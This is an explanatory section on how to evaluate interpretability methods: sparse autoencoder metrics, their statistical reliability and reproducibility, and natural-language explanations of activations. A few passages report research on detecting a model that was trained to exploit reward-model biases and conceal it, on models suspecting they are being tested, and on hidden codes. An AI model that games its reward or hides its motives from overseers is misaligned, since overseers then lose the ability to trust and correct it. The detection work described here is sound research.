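In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found brain regions that appeared to respond to the people's emotions. They had run many statistical tests without correcting for how many they ran. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the demonstration with a BERT model whose weights were random. Some principal components of the model's activations still correlated with whether a film review was positive, and a probe predicted the review's sentiment better than chance.

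Correcting for the number of tests removes the correlations. If one runs 1,000 tests at the usual 5% level, about 50 will succeed by luck. The probe is a harder case, because even a random network passes on some information about the words in its input. To show that training produced a result, one has to compare it with random networks instead of with guessing. Suppose one repeats the analysis on $B$ random networks and $r$ of them score at least as high as the trained one. The p-value, the probability of a result this high if the trained network were no different, is then

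$$p = \frac{1 + r}{B + 1}.$$

Twenty random networks are enough for a p-value of $1/21$, or just below 0.05.

Resetting the weights of a single block tests whether the result depends on that block. Rotating the activations tests whether their particular coordinates matter. The rotation test is useful for claims about neurons but not for FVU, because rotation leaves FVU unchanged.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that a deeper problem would remain even with perfect statistics, because incompatible explanations can fit the same data equally well. It describes an explanation $e$ as something that answers questions $q$ about a network, and defines its error as

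$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_q\big[D(\text{network's answer to } q,\ e\text{'s answer to } q)\big],$$

where $D$ measures the difference between the answers. In these terms, a reconstruction score asks only one kind of question, namely what the activation is at a given token. Two SAEs that answer it equally well are tied, however different their features are. Asking also what the model would predict without a certain feature might separate them. If some explanation answers every question exactly, dropping questions can never reduce the number of perfect explanations. This is a better reason for using several metrics than a general preference for more evidence.

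### Agreement with other measures

In *SAEBench*, the most thorough comparison of SAE metrics, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs and scored them on eight metrics. With fewer than 100 active features, BatchTopK SAEs recovered the most loss, and Matryoshka SAEs recovered less than several other designs. But Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight metrics in the usual range of sparsity.

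One of the five is a measure of feature absorption. A feature for words that start with S may be active on 95% of them but inactive on the rest, where more specific features are active instead. Absorption reduces the number of active features, so training for sparsity encourages it, and it needn't make reconstruction worse. Larger dictionaries generally improved loss recovered and automated interpretability but worsened absorption in every design, although only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs.

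Karvonen and colleagues therefore call good reconstruction at a given sparsity necessary but not sufficient. Disagreement between metrics doesn't by itself show which one is wrong, however, and some of the practical metrics turned out to have serious faults. Chanin, who is also an author of SAEBench, examined two of them:

- Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) starts with a classifier that has learned to use gender, say, as a clue to profession. It removes the SAE features most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.
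- Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) removes the features most important for recognising one class, and checks whether recognition of that class suffers more than recognition of the others.

Chanin tested these metrics on 35 SAEs trained on an artificial model with 16,384 known features. With ten features removed, the rank correlation between TPP and the SAEs' match with the true features was −0.03. For SCR it was 0.65, but it fell to −0.64 with 500 features removed. An SAE that Chanin built with perfect features scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, even with ten features removed. On Gemma-2-2B, both scores fell over the course of training when 500 features were removed, so by these metrics training made the SAEs worse.

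This weakens some of the evidence for Matryoshka SAEs, because SCR and TPP were among the metrics they led on. They also led on absorption, RAVEL and sparse probing (classification from a few features). Sparse probing did well in Chanin's artificial test, with a rank correlation of up to 0.87, but it can't distinguish between good SAEs. With 16 features per probe, accuracy at detecting a single known feature was above 99% for almost every trained SAE, even though the SAEs' average match with the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

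### Repeatability of the score

A metric should give about the same score when one measures the same SAE twice. Chanin ran each evaluation five times on one Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the random seed. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the five scores, the difference between single scores for two SAEs has to exceed

$$t_{0.025,4} \cdot s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s$$

to be significant at the 5% level. The factor $\sqrt{2}$ is there because both scores are noisy, and the value of $t$, 2.78, allows for having estimated $s$ from only five runs.

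| Metric | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing on 113 datasets, five features | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| SCR, ten features removed | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 features removed | 0.094 | 0.083 |

With TPP, one SAE would have to score almost twice as high as another before a single comparison meant anything.

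Training is a second source of noise. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE from three random starting points each. Only seven of 34 metrics showed differences between the variants that were clearly larger than this noise, and four of the seven measured reconstruction. No other metric came close to mean squared error in distinguishing SAEs. This may be one reason researchers rely on it so much, but its precision doesn't show that it measures the right quantity. There may be no good alternative yet for comparing small design choices, since the metrics' rankings of the four variants had an average correlation of only 0.08, compared with 0.44 for four deliberately different SAEs.

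### Repeatability of the features

If an SAE's features are properties of the model, a second SAE trained on the same activations should learn them too. A common measure averages, over the features in one SAE, each feature's highest cosine similarity with any feature in the other. Even random features score above zero, because the measure uses only the best match for each feature. In 100 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.1 with a given one, but the best of 3,200 random directions has a cosine of about 0.35.

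In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu calculated this random level for SAEs trained on a small transformer that does arithmetic. Reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the data), but agreement between TopK SAEs trained from different starting points kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs. It levelled off at 0.73, or 2.44 times the random level. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that, with limited training, reconstruction can look finished while agreement is still within 1.5% of the random level.

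High agreement can also be an artefact of training. Liu found that restarting inactive features during training raised agreement to 0.888 at epoch 10, but agreement then fell below the level reached without restarts. Stopping at epoch 10 would have made the features look unusually reliable.

More data has a similar effect to longer training. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. Even the SAEs trained on 5 million tokens differed only modestly from the reference in loss recovered, and were about as accurate in single-feature probing. But for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of features had a close match in the reference at 5 million tokens, and 29% at 50 million. Several functional scores rose and fell without a clear trend as the data increased,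 so a good functional score doesn't guarantee reproducible features either.

The 29% is less disappointing than it looks, because even two SAEs trained on plenty of data don't learn all the same features. Chanin cites work by Paulo and Belrose in which SAEs trained with different random seeds shared only about 30% of their features. Ghosh and colleagues prove that SAEs trained on more and more data will converge on the same features under four conditions, including that the best solution is unique. If several sets of features are equally good, more data won't determine which one an SAE learns.

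Features that fail to recur may also matter less than their number suggests. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) finds that they individually have little effect on reconstruction or predictions, and mostly respond to rare surface patterns in the text. Together they span subspaces that do recur. For example, two SAEs might describe the same plane with different pairs of axes, in which case only claims about the plane would be repeatable. However, Delisle and Tan found that in several models where PC1 dominates, the most damaging features were the least likely to recur.

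### Does the metric respond when something important changes?

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt faced a similar problem with measures of how alike two networks' activations are. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021), they argued that such a measure should respond to changes that affect what a network can do (sensitivity) and ignore changes that don't (specificity).

The sensitivity test deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest, and used probes to measure how accurately the sentiment of sentences could still be classified. A deletion counted as detected once the measured distance from the original exceeded the distance between two BERT models trained from different random seeds. The widely used measure CKA (centred kernel alignment) detected the deletion only after 97% of the components were gone, when probe accuracy had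 dropped from 80% to 63% (guessing gives 50%). Procrustes distance, an older measure that rotates one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible, detected it after 85% were gone, when accuracy was 70%.

CKA is insensitive because it squares the variances. If one keeps only some of the principal components, its value is

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{\text{kept}} \lambda_i^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}}.$$

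With the variances of 96, 3 and 1 used earlier, deleting the two smaller directions removes 4% of the variance but leaves CKA at 0.9995. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) also attributes the problem to CKA's squaring of the variances. FVU doesn't square them, but it would also do badly on a test of this kind, since it barely changed under the deletions that tripled GPT-2's perplexity in Salfati's experiment.

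A measure can also be too sensitive. A variant of canonical correlation analysis detected the deletions earliest, once 55% of components had been deleted. But by this measure, the seventh layers of two BERT models trained from different seeds were less alike than the seventh layer and any other layer within one model. To balance the two requirements, Ding and colleagues collected many sets of activations, compared each with a reference, and computed the rank correlation between the measured distance and the difference in ability. For deleted components, the correlation was 0.75 for CKA, 0.86 for Procrustes and 0.87 for the canonical correlation measure. All three predicted differences on some unusual test data poorly, with correlations below 0.25.

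The same procedure would work for reconstruction scores. One would collect SAEs or deliberately damaged reconstructions, and compare differences in their scores with differences in the model's behaviour. KL divergence would be a better measure of behaviour than probe accuracy, because probes can decode information the model doesn't use. Ding and colleagues also suggested building models with known hidden behaviours, such as backdoors, and checking whether interpretability tools reveal them.

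### Explanations in plain language

A method that Anthropic published in May 2026 shows how these checks work for something other than an SAE. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used text in place of a sparse code. One copy of a language model describes an activation in up to about 500 tokens, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Reinforcement learning rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction, whether or not they are true, although a penalty keeps the first copy from drifting too far from its starting point. The method scales all activations to the same length, so a few very long ones can't dominate the score.

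Before reinforcement learning, both copies were trained on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, after which they explained 30 to 40% of the variance. Full training raised this to 60 to 80%. Over the same period, the explanations improved on five tests with known answers for all three models, Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Some gains were small. The autoencoder for Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86% on a classification test, so most of that ability came from the initial training on summaries.

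As reconstruction improved, the explanations kept making false claims about the text at a substantial and roughly constant rate, and the writing got worse. In early experiments without the practice stage, some runs produced garbled text even as the variance explained went up. The score was also a poor guide to test performance across models. The autoencoder for Opus 4.6 explained the least variance of the three but did best on four of the five tests. Differences between the models themselves make this hard to interpret.

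Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore relied on checks outside the training objective. They paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French to test whether they contained a hidden code. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the ordinary meaning seems to carry most of the information. Deleting individual true claims harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify which claims were false.

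Other checks used interventions and outside evidence. When Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, the explanation at the end of the first line suggested that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the explanation to be about a mouse and steered the model with the resulting difference in activations. This produced the intended change about half the time. In another case, explanations repeatedly mentioned Russian before the model unexpectedly answered an English prompt in Russian. The researchers suspected faulty training examples and later found some in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response had not.

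There is no known answer for whether a model suspects, without saying so, that it is being tested, so the researchers changed how likely that suspicion should be. The explanations mentioned testing less often when the prompts were more realistic, and more often when the researchers steered the model towards the idea of a test. The explanations flagged only two of 50 transcripts from real coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing tests. These results support using the explanations to compare situations, but not to measure how confident the model is.

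The strongest check used a model that researchers had trained to exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. AI agents that used the explanations to investigate the model identified the cause more often than agents without them, even with no access to the training data. SAEs didn't reliably help. This check is close to the test with planted behaviours that Ding and colleagues had proposed. Explanations from a later layer mentioned particular biases but not the motive behind them, so if the explanations at one layer don't mention something, the model may still represent it at another.

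### What to report

*Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* recommends reporting reconstruction together with agreement between runs and with tests against known answers or practical tasks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds uncertainty, comparisons with randomised networks and a statement of what the result is meant to show. Combined with the evidence above, this suggests a short protocol for a paper that bases claims on a decomposition:

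1. Say whether the claim is about variance, decodable information or what the model uses, and whether it concerns single features or whole subspaces.
2. Give the formula for variance explained, the texts and any excluded tokens, and report content FVU next to total FVU.
3. Report the KL divergence and the rise in loss when the reconstruction replaces the activations, on ordinary text and on the task under study.
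4. Score a clustering baseline, a partly random SAE and a fully random one with the same metrics. For damage to the model's output, compare with random errors that match the SAE's in length and covariance.
5. Train at least three SAEs from different starting points, and report how many features recur and how many would by chance.
6. Repeat each evaluation, and state the smallest difference that it can detect.
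7. For a new metric, show that it ranks a perfect SAE above trained ones on artificial data, and that it responds when someone deletes directions the model needs.
8. Confirm important claims by intervention, and state the replacement value and the control.

Most of these steps take little compute once the SAEs are trained. Training several SAEs takes much more, and for the largest models it may only be practical at one or two layers.

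### Using the network's own neurons

The interpretability company Goodfire argued in October and November 2026 for studying a network's own neurons, which avoids reconstruction. The model itself computes the values of an MLP's neurons, and together these values give the MLP's exact internal state. There is therefore no reconstruction error to weight wrongly, and no second network whose random starting point could change the features.

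Using neurons instead of an SAE removes a real source of error, but researchers must still decide what matters. Nobody can read thousands of neurons at every token, and an explanation limited to the 50 most active ones leaves something out, just as an SAE does. Choosing neurons by activity has the same weakness as choosing directions by variance, because a very active neuron may have little effect on the output. Neurons also often respond to several unrelated concepts, which is why researchers turned to SAEs. The residual stream has no neurons, so a neuron-based account has to describe it through the components that read from it and write to it.
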